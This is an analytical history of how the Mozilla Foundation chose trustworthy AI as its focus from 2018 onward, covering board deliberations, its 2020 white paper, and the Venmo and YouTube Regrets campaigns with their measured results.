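# How the Mozilla Foundation made trustworthy AI its central focus, 2018 to 2025

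## What the Mozilla Foundation did before it chose AI

The Mozilla Foundation is an American nonprofit organisation that owns the maker of the Firefox web browser. It runs fellowships, grants, public campaigns, research and a yearly festival to keep the internet open and safe for its users. In 2019 it made "trustworthy AI" the main focus of that work. It used the term to mean AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust, with people in control and companies answerable for harm. Until then the Foundation had organised its programmes around a broader idea, "internet health". It drew its method for concentrating on AI from its work in 2018, when it spent a year on a narrower theme, personal data.

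### The Foundation, the Corporation and the board

Mozilla began in 1998, when Netscape, an early web browser company, released its browser's code to the public. The Mozilla Foundation started in 2003 with $2 million in seed funding from Netscape, according to *This is who we are*, a short history on the Foundation's website. The Foundation wholly owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, but each has its own board.

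The Mozilla Corporation, the Foundation's subsidiary, is far larger than its parent. According to *State of Mozilla 2016*, Mozilla's annual report, the Corporation had just over 1,000 staff and an income of $506 million, most of it royalties from Firefox's search partners. The Foundation had 80 employees and an income of $23.4 million. Individual donors and other foundations gave $13.8 million of that, and the Corporation paid $8.3 million in royalties, so a little over a third of the Foundation's money depended on the browser. Browser income can change sharply from year to year. The Corporation earned about $436 million in 2018, down from $542 million in 2017, according to *State of Mozilla 2018*, which described 2017 as an outlier.

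The Foundation's board oversees the strategy of its programmes. It meets four times a year, usually twice in person, and approves finances in the first quarter and reviews strategy in the third, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Board* page on the Mozilla wiki. Since September 2020 the page has linked to public copies of the slides that staff present to the board, going back to January 2018. These slides are the most detailed record of how the Foundation picked its themes. They contain what managers told their supervisors, which is a reason to check any claims of success against other documents.

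Mark Surman was the Foundation's executive director for 15 years. Mitchell Baker, the Foundation's chair, announced his appointment in August 2008 in a blog post, *Mark Surman* (2008), after a long search in which many of Mozilla's volunteer contributors had questioned him. According to Mozilla's biography of him, Surman had earlier been founding director of telecentre.org, a $26 million initiative that connected community technology centres in more than 30 countries, and had held a fellowship to explore open source approaches to philanthropy.

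### The 2016 strategy and the idea of internet health

In the early 2010s much of the Foundation's work was teaching. It ran web-making tools for beginners, a system of digital badges for skills, and local learning networks called Hives. When staff began a long-term plan in December 2014, their first idea was a "Mozilla Academy" that would teach people everywhere to use the web. The Mozilla Foundation's *MoFo 2020* wiki page ("MoFo" is the in-house abbreviation) has a timeline of what followed. In June 2015 the board approved a general direction with universal web literacy as its goal. By September staff had decided that literacy was too narrow and that the Foundation should advocate on a wider set of issues. The board approved the broader strategy in October, and the draft plan and 2016 budget on 17 December.

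The strategy was to build a movement by supporting and connecting outside people and groups who shared the Foundation's aims, and to leave products to the Corporation. Looking back in autumn 2018, Surman wrote that the Foundation had decided to put "100% of its efforts" into this. But in the December 2015 post *Mozilla Foundation 2020 Strategy*, Surman wrote that a significant portion of the plan was not new, and that the only truly new part was explicitly setting an agenda.

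That agenda took about a year to get its name. Surman's post listed three issues to start with: online privacy, digital inclusion and web literacy. In November 2016 staff adopted "internet health" as the term for a full set of five, as the slides of the Mozilla Foundation's *Fuel the Movement* (2016) record. The strategy page defines them roughly as follows:

- Privacy and security: people understand and can control how others collect and use their data, and companies and governments protect it.
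- Open innovation, or openness: open source and open standards stay at the heart of the internet, so that anyone can create and compete online without asking permission.
- Decentralisation: the platforms people use every day work with one another, and information moves freely between them.
- Web literacy: people have the skills to read, write and take part online.
- Digital inclusion: everyone can reach the whole internet and has a chance to shape it.

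In a letter accompanying the first Internet Health Report in January 2017, Surman argued that the internet needed a movement like environmentalism. Few people in the 1960s knew the planet's health was at risk, he wrote, but campaigners had since brought obscure matters such as the ozone layer into mainstream politics. The letter mentioned AI alongside connected devices and autonomous systems, as one of the technologies that would leave people living inside a computer rather than simply using one, but did not yet treat it as a separate issue.

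### Three kinds of programme

The Foundation sorted its work under three headings, which it kept when it later turned to AI.

"Shape the agenda" meant publishing and arguing, and its main product was the Internet Health Report. The 2017 edition was a prototype, numbered 0.1, with an online forum for discussing how to measure the internet's health. The first complete edition came out in April 2018, with around 50 articles in four languages, according to the wiki history of Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*. Researchers, activists and Mozilla fellows helped compile it, drawing mostly on existing research and looking for links between issues that specialists tend to treat separately. Mozilla's *2018 Internet Health Report* (2018) page describes this aim as looking at "the human experience of the Internet as a whole". The report's three spotlight articles covered the security of connected devices,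 "fake news" and the size of the largest technology companies.

The 2018 edition drew 90,308 visitors in the first half of the year against a target of 1.4 million, and readers downloaded 11,365 copies against a target of 150,000, according to the 2018 goals page on the Mozilla Foundation's public wiki. Staff attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the "snippet", a short promotional message that Firefox showed its users. If they were right, much of the earlier audience had come through the browser, and the Foundation had a smaller audience of its own than the prototype's traffic suggested.

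"Connect leaders" covered fellowships, awards and MozFest, the annual festival. The awards included the Responsible Computer Science Challenge of 2018, which set aside $3.6 million for professors who build ethics into computing courses. The Foundation's spending on fellowships and grants rose from $2.8 million in 2016 to $4.5 million in 2017, while it spun out or wound down the Hives. Its relations with donors were also changing. *Investment Impact Evaluation* (2021), Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin's evaluation of the programme, quotes a staff member who recalled a wish to stop being "very funder driven" and to design the work as an equal partner with outside funders.

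"Rally citizens" meant campaigns aimed at consumers, companies and lawmakers. In November 2017 the Foundation launched *Privacy Not Included*, a holiday shopping guide that reviewed the privacy of toys and other connected products. The 2018 edition covered 76 products and let readers record how uneasy each one made them on a "Creep-o-meter". Staff valued the guide because it reached people who would never find the Internet Health Report.

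### "Your data and you"

The Foundation worked on five issues and had no obvious focus. For 2017 it had tried a theme, bringing privacy and security into the mainstream, but the plan did not assign the theme a share of spending. For 2018 the theme was "your data and you". In the slides for the Mozilla Foundation's *MoFo Board Meeting* (January 2018), staff defined this as "exploring the data we create, the platforms and devices that collect it", together with ways to secure data and the laws that protect it. About 60% of investments, content and activities across all programmes were to go to the theme.

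Each existing programme, rather than a new department, was to direct part of its work towards data. The fellowship team would do this through its choice of fellows, the campaigners through their choice of targets, and the festival through its programme. The remaining 40% or so stayed free for other internet health work. In Mozilla Foundation board slides of November 2018, staff proposed reusing this arrangement for AI, "using the model we started in 2018".

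Two months into 2018, news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The Foundation quickly ran a campaign aimed at Facebook. Staff told the board in the April 2018 slides that monthly sessions on the Foundation's website had risen from about 5,000 in January to 86,000 in March, with campaign and fellowship pages drawing most of the traffic. The first full Internet Health Report appeared as the US Congress was preparing to question Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In Mozilla's launch post, *A Scandal, a Napkin and the Health of the Internet*, Surman argued that data collection, targeted advertising, fake accounts and Facebook's hold on news distribution were parts of one problem.

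The timing was lucky, because staff had picked the theme before the story broke. In Mozilla Foundation board slides from February 2019, they recalled that the report, the fellows and the campaigns had then "all seemed perfectly on point". Few themes coincide with a scandal of that size in their first quarter, so the year is weak evidence that a theme will draw public attention by itself.

The February 2019 slides do not show whether the Foundation met its target of devoting 60% of programme spending to the theme. They report that 17 of 35 fellows (49%) worked on the theme, that 90% of campaigns dealt with it, and that MozFest took the title "Data Done Right". Without the budget for each programme, nobody can work out the overall share of spending. In board slides of April 2019, staff used the same counts as the baseline for the AI goal, which had its own 60% target, so that baseline had the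 same weakness.

Other figures for 2018 were mixed:

| Goal for 2018 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grants raised | $7.7 million | $10.9 million |
| Individual donations | $4.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Growth of email list | 20% | 9.6% |
| Share of online fundraising from data campaigns (first half) | 50% | 2.7% |

Foundations were willing to pay for the work, but the public gave less and signed up more slowly than staff had hoped. Research that year found that people mostly held themselves responsible for the security of their data, and the campaigns had not persuaded them to place more of that responsibility on companies.

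Inside the organisation, "Your data and you" did better. Staff told the board that programmes and community had taken up the theme quickly and that it had helped to focus their work, but that people "sought more guidance and specifics". The theme named a subject without saying what should change, and staff described the AI goal as partly a response to "this ask for something more concrete". The Foundation's evaluation of its 2016 to 2018 programmes, finished that summer, similarly found that Mozilla needed to state "what winning looks like". It also found that Mozilla and its allies were well placed to tap public concern about the big platforms but had not yet done so.

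### The Venmo campaign

Staff presented one campaign to the board as the best example of the theme. Venmo is a mobile payment app owned by PayPal, and in 2018 anyone could see its users' transactions unless the users changed a setting. In July the privacy researcher Hang Do Thi Duc, a Mozilla fellow, released *Public By Default*. Do Thi Duc had collected transactions through Venmo's public API, an interface that lets outside software request data. In a post titled *Dear Venmo*, Ashley Boyd, Mozilla's vice president of advocacy, recounted how Do Thi Duc could follow a couple's quarrel on Valentine's Day, one woman's junk food habits and a marijuana dealer's business. The post came with a petition asking Venmo to make transactions private by default, which had 17,000 signatures by late August.

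In September campaigners took the petition, which by then had more than 25,000 signatures, to Venmo's New York headquarters. That week Mozilla released a poll of 1,009 Americans, run with the research firm Ipsos, in which 77% of respondents said payment apps should not make transaction details public by default. Venmo had not formally replied, according to Mozilla's *25,000 Americans Urge Venmo to Update Its Privacy Settings*.

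Venmo then made a change, which the Foundation counted as a win. "Venmo restricted its API after Mozilla's campaign", staff wrote in their report on the year's goals. They listed it under a target for getting a major corporation to change policy through a campaign in the European Union, though they conceded that Venmo was not an EU case. In February 2019, they told the board that the campaign showed quality can matter more than quantity. They said 25,000 signatures had been enough because the campaign made the right request to the right company at the right time.

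Six months later, Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in a letter to PayPal that Venmo had changed its rate limit, which caps how much public data a program can pull in a given time (EFF and Mozilla, 2019). But another researcher had since collected 7 million more transactions, payments were still public by default, and users could not hide their friend lists. Venmo added a setting for friend lists only in 2021, after reporters had found President Biden's account. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Venmoes PayPal CEO Dan Schulman* called this "too little too late". The campaign had won press coverage and a technical restriction, but not what the petition asked for.

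### Mozilla's own AI

Mozilla was also building some AI in these years, all on a small scale. Its best-known projects were Deep Speech, an open source engine that turns speech into text, and Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings that anyone could use to train such engines. When Mozilla first released them in November 2017, it reported that Deep Speech got 6.5% of words wrong on a standard test of recorded English, and that Common Voice held 500 hours of speech from nearly 20,000 people. By February 2019, the collection had grown to about 1,400 hours in 18 languages. Outside developers had built the engine into voice assistants and a telephone system, but Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices* described both projects as "still in their research phase".

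In *Getting crisper about 'better AI'*, a spring 2019 post, Surman called Mozilla's work on AI technology "modest at this point" and gave this as one reason for approaching AI through the movement. Mozilla could influence the technology through fellows, campaigns and allies without having to write the code itself.

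## How staff and board chose AI, 2018 to 2019

Staff and board took a little over a year to make the choice. In November 2018 the board supported making AI the focus of the Foundation's work for the next few years, and by August 2019 staff and board had agreed on what they wanted to change about AI.

### Four candidates and five criteria

In mid-July 2018 the Foundation's executives were collecting the board's feedback on themes and an "impact agenda", according to the weekly staff notes of 16 July. This led to the idea of an "impact goal", one specific change in the world that would take up most programme resources for several years. Staff asked which concrete improvements to the internet's health they wanted to make over the next three to five years.

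Their plan for the third quarter was to draft 5 to 10 candidate goals, together with criteria for judging them, according to the timeline in the Mozilla Foundation's archive of the decision. Fellows and outside partners added ideas, and the list grew to more than a dozen before staff cut it to four. The Mozilla Foundation's project wiki from early 2019 describes them roughly as follows:

- Better machine decision making: people understand when machines make decisions for them, work alongside the machines and can fix mistakes.
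- Online ad economy: nobody uses what people click on, look at or buy to manipulate them without their consent.
- Respect online: women and gender minorities can share opinions and ideas without fear.
- Digital bodies: people control the digital copies of their face, voice and DNA.

Surman wrote in a March 2019 post that the three alternatives to focusing on AI were making the ad economy more ethical, combating online harassment and countering the rush to biometrics. He called them all worthy topics.

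Staff judged the candidates on five criteria, each with its own test questions:

- Ambition: would the work affect many people or many parts of the world, and could it set off further changes?
- Winability: where was success likely, how much of it depended on things Mozilla could influence, and would partial success still be worth having?
- Momentum: were allies already making progress on the problem?
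- Resonance: did the public know about the issue, and did it touch concerns people already had about life online?
- Fit: did the work suit Mozilla's principles, its expertise and its existing staff and fellows?

The criteria were sensible, but staff wrote them in the same quarter as the first candidates rather than settling them beforehand. The reasons the wiki gives for the final choice are also less specific than the criteria. Staff believed the AI goal would build on existing programmes, bring more collaboration, make Mozilla's messages clearer and offer milestones to measure, all of which could have applied to any of the four candidates. The only one of the five reasons about AI itself was that Mozilla could ask tough questions and add nuance to the public debate.

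### The board meeting of November 2018

During the autumn, staff sought reactions at MozFest and discussed progress with the board's programme committee. The executive team then settled on one recommendation. In board slides of 15 November 2018, staff proposed "better machine decision making" and asked directors whether they supported it and, if not, what would have to change.

Staff argued that an impact goal would focus the programmes and make them measurable, give allies something concrete to work on, and move the story about the internet from fear to ambition. They then argued that the timing was right for AI. They said it was the next generation of computing and would shape digital life, and that technologists, lawmakers and opinion makers were already deciding which values would guide it. Many people wanted Mozilla to be involved, staff wrote, "even if our role in the tech is limited".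 The slides opened with a remark by Alan Davidson, the Mozilla Corporation's vice president for trust and policy, that the goal would have Mozilla "skating ahead of the puck".

The proposal was to direct 50 to 60% of fellows, campaigns and other programme resources towards the goal, as the Foundation had done with its data theme that year. Staff listed winnability among the criteria but did not argue in the slides that the goal was winnable. A separate brief compared all four options against the criteria.

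The team recommended the goal "and the board supported" it, according to Mozilla Foundation board slides from February 2019. A timeline in the foundation's February 2020 board slides places the selection of the AI theme at the end of 2018. Along with its support, the board asked staff to sharpen the focus, reword the goal, say what they would do in 2019 and talk to more people, especially technologists.

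By February the goal had widened slightly. The version that staff now quoted as the original covered decisions that machines make "for us and about us". Decisions "about us" include a bank's software turning down a loan, even though the applicant never asked a machine to decide anything.

### What "better" meant, and whose AI

At the meeting on 6 and 7 February 2019, staff told the board that the benefits and risks of AI come from the tasks people give algorithms and the data they feed them. So their working definition of "better" was that developers and companies make ethical design decisions when they use AI and choose data, and put users' interests first. Informed citizens and policymakers would push for the same things through the products they chose and the policies they made.

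Staff also narrowed their focus to large consumer platforms, from social networks to smart speakers, because most people encountered AI there and Mozilla had traditionally worked on consumer technology. Among possible audiences, they singled out technologists, meaning the developers, designers, data scientists and product managers who decide how companies use AI. Staff admitted they did not know whether these people would want to engage with Mozilla.

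Directors still had no new wording, so they spent part of the meeting brainstorming it. According to Mozilla Foundation staff notes of 25 February 2019, the executives then kept the 60% target but relabelled the objective from "impact" to "theme", and gave themselves until mid-year to work out how to describe the impact. For the moment, the AI goal was as vague as the data theme it was meant to improve on.

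Work went ahead anyway. In the March post, Surman described the method as a repeated cycle of acting, refining the thinking and involving the community. The first steps included funding artists whose work dealt with automated censorship and discriminatory hiring, covering more AI products in the *Privacy Not Included* guide, and asking how European data protection law could apply to AI.

On 23 April, after the Foundation had talked to nearly 100 AI experts and activists, Surman made the case for consumer technology at greater length in *Why AI + consumer tech?* He defined consumer technology as general-purpose internet products for personal use, such as search engines, online shops, home assistants, phones and self-driving cars. The companies that made these products, including Google, Amazon and Facebook, had great power over where AI was going. The products also caused harm that people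 could fix. Surman wrote that YouTube often recommended ever more extreme videos because its main business rule was to keep people watching as long as possible.

Surman also argued that Mozilla should focus on consumer products because few organisations concentrated on them. He considered police use of facial recognition, software that sorts job applications and military AI important, but AI Now in the United States and AlgorithmWatch in Europe already worked on such issues, and he said Mozilla "taking a lead in these areas wouldn't add much". He called the decision 90% made and invited objections.

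The drawback of this choice was that Mozilla would play only a supporting role where a single automated decision can do the most damage. *Our Thinking Around AI*, a 2020 Mozilla Foundation post, argues that a YouTube recommendation may do less harm than a refused loan, but that recommendations to very large numbers of people can together shape political systems. This is a fair argument for including consumer platforms, but it does not show that they matter more than policing or credit. The case for the focus rests mainly on the gap Mozilla saw among existing organisations. The Foundation's "paper trail" of the project dates the narrowing to April 2019, and Surman confirmed it in August.

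### From five options to two

After choosing consumer technology, Mozilla still had to decide what to change about it. Surman had listed five possibilities in the spring post on "better AI". Mozilla could help users question or opt out of automated decisions, act as a watchdog over companies, encourage open source software and training data, focus on one region such as Europe, or defend rights such as privacy and free expression more broadly.

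The project had a formal process for deciding. The Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/AITheoryofChange* page names Surman and the board as the decision makers and sets out an open consultation, first with staff and close allies and then with the public, due to close on 26 May. It also explains why a region was an unlikely choice: staff thought geography was a matter for individual programmes. The options then fell away as follows:

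| Option | Spring post | May post | July board slides | August post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (user empowerment) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability (watchdog) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One region | Yes | No | No | No |

The board met in Berlin on 9 and 10 July 2019. Mozilla Foundation staff notes of 8 July mention a gathering on AI there that week with board members and outside partners. In slides for the board meeting, staff proposed three long-term outcomes. Citizens and governments would hold companies to account when their AI discriminated, abused data or harmed people. Designers would build AI with personal agency in mind, so that people knew when machines were making decisions and could question them or opt out. Open source software, models and datasets would help people "historically shut out of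 AI" to shape its future. Rights was no longer a separate option, though the accountability outcome covered discrimination and the abuse of data.

Seven weeks later there were two outcomes, personal agency and corporate accountability. Surman wrote in *Digging Deeper on 'Trustworthy AI'*, published on 28 August, that the Foundation would concentrate on these and that the board had agreed on the long-term focus in July. According to the paper trail, the overarching goal was now "in a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings".

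Surman credited the choice of agency and accountability to community consultations and did not mention open source. His account explains only part of the change, because if the consultation closed in May as planned, staff already had its results when they proposed three outcomes in July. Open source was more probably dropped during the discussions in Berlin or when executives redrafted the outcomes in August. Dropping it was surprising, since Mozilla was best known for open source and its small AI projects were examples of it. The Foundation returned to openness in later years.

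Surman's post is also the best evidence that the board approved the new focus. The February 2020 slides record only that staff "consulted" the board in Berlin.

### Three names for the goal

In November 2018 the board agreed that the name "better machine decision making" needed rewording. By July 2019 staff were using "healthy AI", which matched "internet health", but they told the board that language was still their biggest challenge. They were choosing between "ethical", "responsible" and "healthy", and took comfort that "everyone else is, too".

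Mozilla Foundation staff notes of 26 August 2019 still use the term "healthy AI". Two days later, on the Foundation's monthly call, Surman told staff that a colleague, Becca Ricks, had looked at the literature and that the term from then on would be "trustworthy AI". According to the notes of the call in the Mozilla Foundation's *MoFo Monthly Call Agenda* (2019), the plan for upcoming campaigns still included "healthy AI" later in the same meeting. Surman's post came out that day with the new term in its title. By mid-September the term was in the name of the staff's regular call on the AI objective, according to Mozilla Foundation staff notes of 16 September 2019, and in November staff used it with the board.

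Mozilla took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from the European High Level Expert Group on AI, according to a 2020 edit to the Mozilla Foundation's wiki. The group advised the European Commission and had published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. Mozilla's own definition includes demonstrable trust and accountability, and makes privacy, transparency and human well-being key considerations in design. It covers AI systems, how people deploy them, and the results. The term gave Mozilla a shared vocabulary with European policymakers. It also put the burden of proof on whoever builds or runs a system, which the earlier word, "better", had not done.

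### Counting the shift to AI

The target for 2019 was to spend 60% of programme resources on the AI goal. In the July 2019 slides, staff wrote that 70% of incoming fellowships related to AI "in some way", but their progress table gave 75% of fellows. About a quarter of that year's Internet Health Report was on AI. None of these figures is a share of resources, and in an appendix staff noted beside the 60% target that it "needs metric design".

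Staff expected most of the Foundation's $7 million in fellowships and awards for 2019 to go to AI. In August Surman put the year's investment at $3.5 million for the Responsible Computer Science Challenge and $2 million in fellowships and awards for engineers, artists, lawyers and activists. But the Challenge dated from 2018, before the board had chosen AI. Staff counted it as AI spending because the vast majority of the first proposals mentioned AI or machine learning, so some of the shift came from reclassifying existing work. In February the board had been pleased to learn, from a list of planned activities, how much AI-related work the Foundation was already doing.

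The AI label was also broad. The year's campaigns covered political advertising on Facebook and YouTube's recommendations, and one award went to *Stealing Ur Feelings*, an interactive video about facial recognition. Parts of the rejected goals on advertising and biometrics therefore continued under that label.

The fellowships changed most clearly. The year's final figures, in the February 2020 slides, show that 26 of 31 new fellows (84%) worked on AI, whereas about half of fellows worked on the data theme in 2018. The Foundation chooses its fellows, so this was a change in what it paid for. For the organisation as a whole, staff reported only "significant AI work in all programs". They never gave the board an overall percentage, so whether the Foundation reached 60% is unknown. A January 2020 edit to Mozilla's wiki confirms that it had committed to that figure.

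A deeper problem was what staff called the "metrics gap". The Foundation could count its fellows and describe a world with healthier AI, but it had no intermediate measures to show whether the fellows were bringing that world closer. Consultants had found that the staff's working objectives had little connection with the Foundation's theory of change, the diagram meant to link its activities to their long-term effects. Staff told the board that this was partly because the activities in the diagram had been "notional".

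According to Mozilla Foundation staff notes of 5 August 2019, the consultants were Aleron, a firm the Foundation was about to give more work. The notes also describe a September retreat at which staff would set specific outcomes and activities for AI. Staff had not finished the strategy for measuring performance by the end of the year and carried it over into 2020.

### An organisation with little AI of its own

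Some people inside Mozilla doubted that AI suited it. One recalled in *Our Thinking Around AI* being unconvinced at first because Mozilla's products did not depend on AI and many other organisations were already working on the subject. In interviews, experts answered the second doubt by repeatedly telling Mozilla that consumer technology had too few watchdogs.

Surman's answer to the first doubt was to work through the movement instead of through code. All the goals under discussion were outcomes for users and society, not advances in the technology. His answer is persuasive for accountability, because a campaign group can show that a recommendation system does harm, and press the company to change it, without running a video site. It can also hire people who have worked on the technology, as the Foundation did with Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who became a fellow in 2019.

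The plan was weaker where it depended on technologists, the audience staff had singled out in February. In Mozilla Foundation board slides of 14 November 2019, staff wrote that the AI work could succeed only if more people with expertise in the field were involved. They said they lacked, among others, people who worked on building more trustworthy products, specialists in the shared management of data, and people who knew about AI in Asia and Africa. They proposed adding up to four non-voting advisers to the board's programme committee. The board evidently accepted, since its agenda for February 2020 included approving the first two.

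At that February meeting, staff were still proposing "a very strong emphasis" on relationships with technical people, and a bigger push on industry in 2021. They summed up their 2019 message as "don't just critique AI, build something different", and acknowledged that they now had to show what building meant. This was harder because the organisation's own AI work was modest.

### A theme within internet health

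Internet health stayed in the Foundation's plans alongside AI. In the July 2019 slides, staff told the board that the overall focus "remains" a healthier internet, and that the AI theme was a way to add focus and momentum. They repeated this in February 2020, listing internet health under the heading "enduring" and AI under "right now". The original plan had kept about 40% of resources for "a long tail of internet health issues".

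The Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* later described trustworthy AI as having become "the main focus" of its movement building in 2019. The name and the two outcomes do date from that year, but the board had picked the subject in 2018. In the *MoFo Programs Year in Review* (2023), staff told the board that the Foundation had chosen trustworthy AI to establish itself as a credible voice in debates about technology and society. In 2018, staff had argued instead that many people already wanted Mozilla involved.

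## The 2020 plan and the 2022 report devoted to AI

By late 2019 the Foundation wanted agency and accountability in consumer AI, but it had not set out who would have to do what to achieve them. It did so in a white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*. Staff published version 0.9 for comment in May 2020. The final version came out on 15 December, according to the paper's record page, Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020). Mozilla updated the paper in 2024.

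Mozilla opened the consultation with a post titled *Request for comment*, after the process engineers have long used to agree on internet standards. Digital rights groups in Poland, civil rights activists in the United States, machine learning experts and European policymakers responded. When Mozilla released the final text, it wrote that their comments had led it to sharpen its definitions of AI and consumer technology and to say more about racial justice. Companies took less part than staff had hoped, even though the plan began with changing how industry works.

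In the same announcement, Mozilla wrote that it was focusing its yearly "$20M+" in movement-building spending on trustworthy AI. That figure is closer to the Foundation's whole budget in a normal year than to its spending on AI. In board slides from February 2021, Foundation staff forecast total spending of $18.6 million, including administration and fundraising, for 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel and events.

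### What the white paper proposed

Mozilla defined AI in the paper as everything from algorithms and automation to complex machine learning systems "and the social actors involved in maintaining those systems". It conceded that the term had come to cover many fuzzy ideas, but kept it because the public, industry and policymakers used it.

Since 2019, Mozilla had also broadened its definition of consumer technology to include algorithmic lending and hiring platforms, which Surman had earlier left to other organisations. The definition still excluded police and military uses. Mozilla argued that companies often make a technology normal in consumer products before governments adopt it, so work on consumer products could influence government uses. That is sometimes true, but some technology starts in government and reaches consumers later, as the internet did after growing out of a US defence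 research network.

The paper lists seven problems, which Mozilla's *Executive Summary* describes roughly as follows:

- Monopoly and centralisation: only a handful of very large companies have the resources to build AI.
- Data privacy and governance: developers often collect and share people's data invasively.
- Bias and discrimination: models and data reflect existing bias, and marginalised groups suffer most from the results.
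- Accountability and transparency: many companies do not explain how their systems work.
- Industry norms: companies release products quickly, without questioning the values built into them.
- Exploitation of workers and the environment: AI depends on hidden human labour and uses a great deal of energy.
- Safety and security: attackers may exploit AI systems.

Mozilla responded to these problems with a theory of change that has four fronts. Short-term outcomes (one to three years) are meant to lead to medium-term outcomes (three to five years), and then to agency and accountability. Each front has one medium-term outcome and four short-term ones. Mozilla's *The Path Forward* lists all 16 short-term outcomes, and the table gives one for each front.

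| Front | Medium-term outcome | One of its short-term outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norms | People who build AI increasingly use trustworthy AI guidelines and technologies | Engineers and designers trained in trustworthy AI are in high demand |
| New technology and products | Early adopters take up trustworthy products | Developers have more trustworthy "building blocks" to work with |
| Consumer demand | Consumers choose trustworthy products and demand them where there are none | Citizens press companies and hold them accountable |
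| Regulation | New and existing laws make AI more trustworthy | Regulators have the data and expertise to scrutinise consumer AI |

The plan had two halves, agency and accountability. Agency was proactive and depended mainly on better norms and technology, while accountability was reactive and depended on consumers and governments who could respond when something went wrong.

Mozilla believed that it needed progress on all four fronts, and it argued this mainly from precedent. According to Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change*, four groups together ended Microsoft's control of the web in the early 2000s: regulators restrained the company, open source developers created Firefox, web developers adopted open standards, and consumers moved to the new browsers and web applications.

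The comparison has two weaknesses. A small organisation could write a browser and give it away, but hardly anyone can afford to build AI, which is the first problem on Mozilla's own list. Opening the browser market also did not prevent a new concentration of power. Mozilla named Gmail and Facebook as applications that the victory made possible, and their owners became two of the dominant companies that worried it in 2020.

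Open source, which Mozilla had dropped from its long-term outcomes in 2019, had a small place in the plan. It returned as a means of achieving the short-term outcome about building blocks, with Deep Speech and Common Voice as Mozilla's own contributions. Mozilla gave more attention there to new ways of governing data, such as trusts and cooperatives through which people manage their data together.

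### YouTube Regrets, from volunteers to regulators

Mozilla's campaign on YouTube's recommendations illustrates how the theory links an activity to an outcome. Volunteers would donate data about what YouTube recommended to them. Mozilla would turn the data into evidence that citizens and regulators would use to demand openness, and new laws would make the company answerable for its system.

The campaign began in 2019 with 28 stories of people whom YouTube's recommendations had led to disturbing videos. In 2020 Mozilla moved from anecdotes to collecting reports through a browser extension, RegretsReporter. A volunteer who regretted watching a video could click an icon to send Mozilla its title, its view count and how they had reached it. They could add a comment and a "trail" of up to five YouTube pages they had just visited. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched,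 so researchers could calculate how often regrets occurred.

By the end of May 2021, 37,380 people had installed the RegretsReporter browser extension, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021). Of these, 1,662 (about 4%) reported videos, sending 3,362 reports from 91 countries. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined so people could describe any bad experience.

The best-known result was that 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. That share is about what one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than others, since recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time, according to a YouTube executive whom Mozilla cites in the same study. The journalist Casey Newton also suggested that the story drawn from the study could mislead, according to Creator Handbook's *New study shows potential flaw with YouTube's algorithm*.

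A comparison of reporting rates is better evidence. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla put the difference at 40%, though the rounded figures give about 45%. Both rates are low, with about one in 700 recommended videos reported, and people may be more willing to report a video YouTube recommended than one they searched for.

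Rates were also about 60% higher in countries where English was not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 compared with 11.0 where it was. Mozilla took this as a sign that YouTube had a bigger problem outside English-speaking markets, but accepted that differences in reporting habits or internet use might explain some of the gap.

At the University of Exeter, 41 research assistants assessed 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's own rules. From their answers, Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of reported videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. In its press release, Mozilla (2021) nevertheless said the recommended videos "often violate the platform's very own content policies". Pandemic videos made up 14% of the videos judged unsuitable in English and 36% of those in other languages, but these percentages are based on only about 140 videos.

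Mozilla acknowledged most of these limits. It wrote that its volunteers might not resemble other users and that the study could show what happened but not why. It also disclosed that Google, which owns YouTube, was the default search engine in Firefox in many regions, so the campaign put pressure on a business partner.

In response, a YouTube spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that the company had made "over 30 different changes" in the past year to reduce recommendations of harmful content. YouTube also said that its surveys found users satisfied, and that it could not properly review Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" or the validity of its data, according to Pollack Media's *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen*. Outsiders, in turn, could not check whether YouTube's changes had worked, which strengthened Mozilla's central demand that platforms let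 independent researchers audit their recommendation systems.

The study's effect on laws and companies is harder to establish. Mozilla asked lawmakers to require such access, but the European Commission had already proposed it in its draft Digital Services Act, so the study could support the idea but did not originate it. Staff wanted policymakers, or people who influence them, to cite Mozilla's data or models 25 times in work on transparency during 2021. By November they had counted 17 citations and were looking for a better way to track them, according to that month's Mozilla Foundation board slides. A citation indicates that somebody used the evidence, but not that a company changed its system. In September 2022 Mozilla released a second study, with data from 22,722 people, on how much control users have over YouTube's recommendations.

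### The targets for 2020

After the "metrics gap" of 2019, staff set numerical targets for 2020, and Mozilla posted them on its public wiki. Several of the targets concerned "data stewardship", Mozilla's name for the new ways of governing data. Staff reported the final results to the board in February 2021.

| Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| 250 people and organisations help map projects and comment on the white paper | 147 |
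| 25 collaborations on concrete trustworthy AI projects | 35 |
| $3 million raised for data stewardship | About $6 million |
| 10 awards or fellowships on data stewardship | 11 |
| 3 million page views, mostly of content on trustworthy AI | 2.6 million |
| 75,000 new subscribers from sources aimed at people aged 18 to 35 | 75,044 |
| 25,000 people share information about how AI works | 22,000 |
| 30% more partners | 34% |
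| 4 new partners in the global South report closer links with Mozilla's work | 0 |

Staff told the board that they had met 12 of the organisation's 15 targets, but the appendix to the same slides shows that they had met ten at most. It records four clear misses in the programmes, all in the table, and a fifth in administration, where staff had finished only 20% of a review of job descriptions. The figure for the global South was zero partly because staff had not yet surveyed the new partners.

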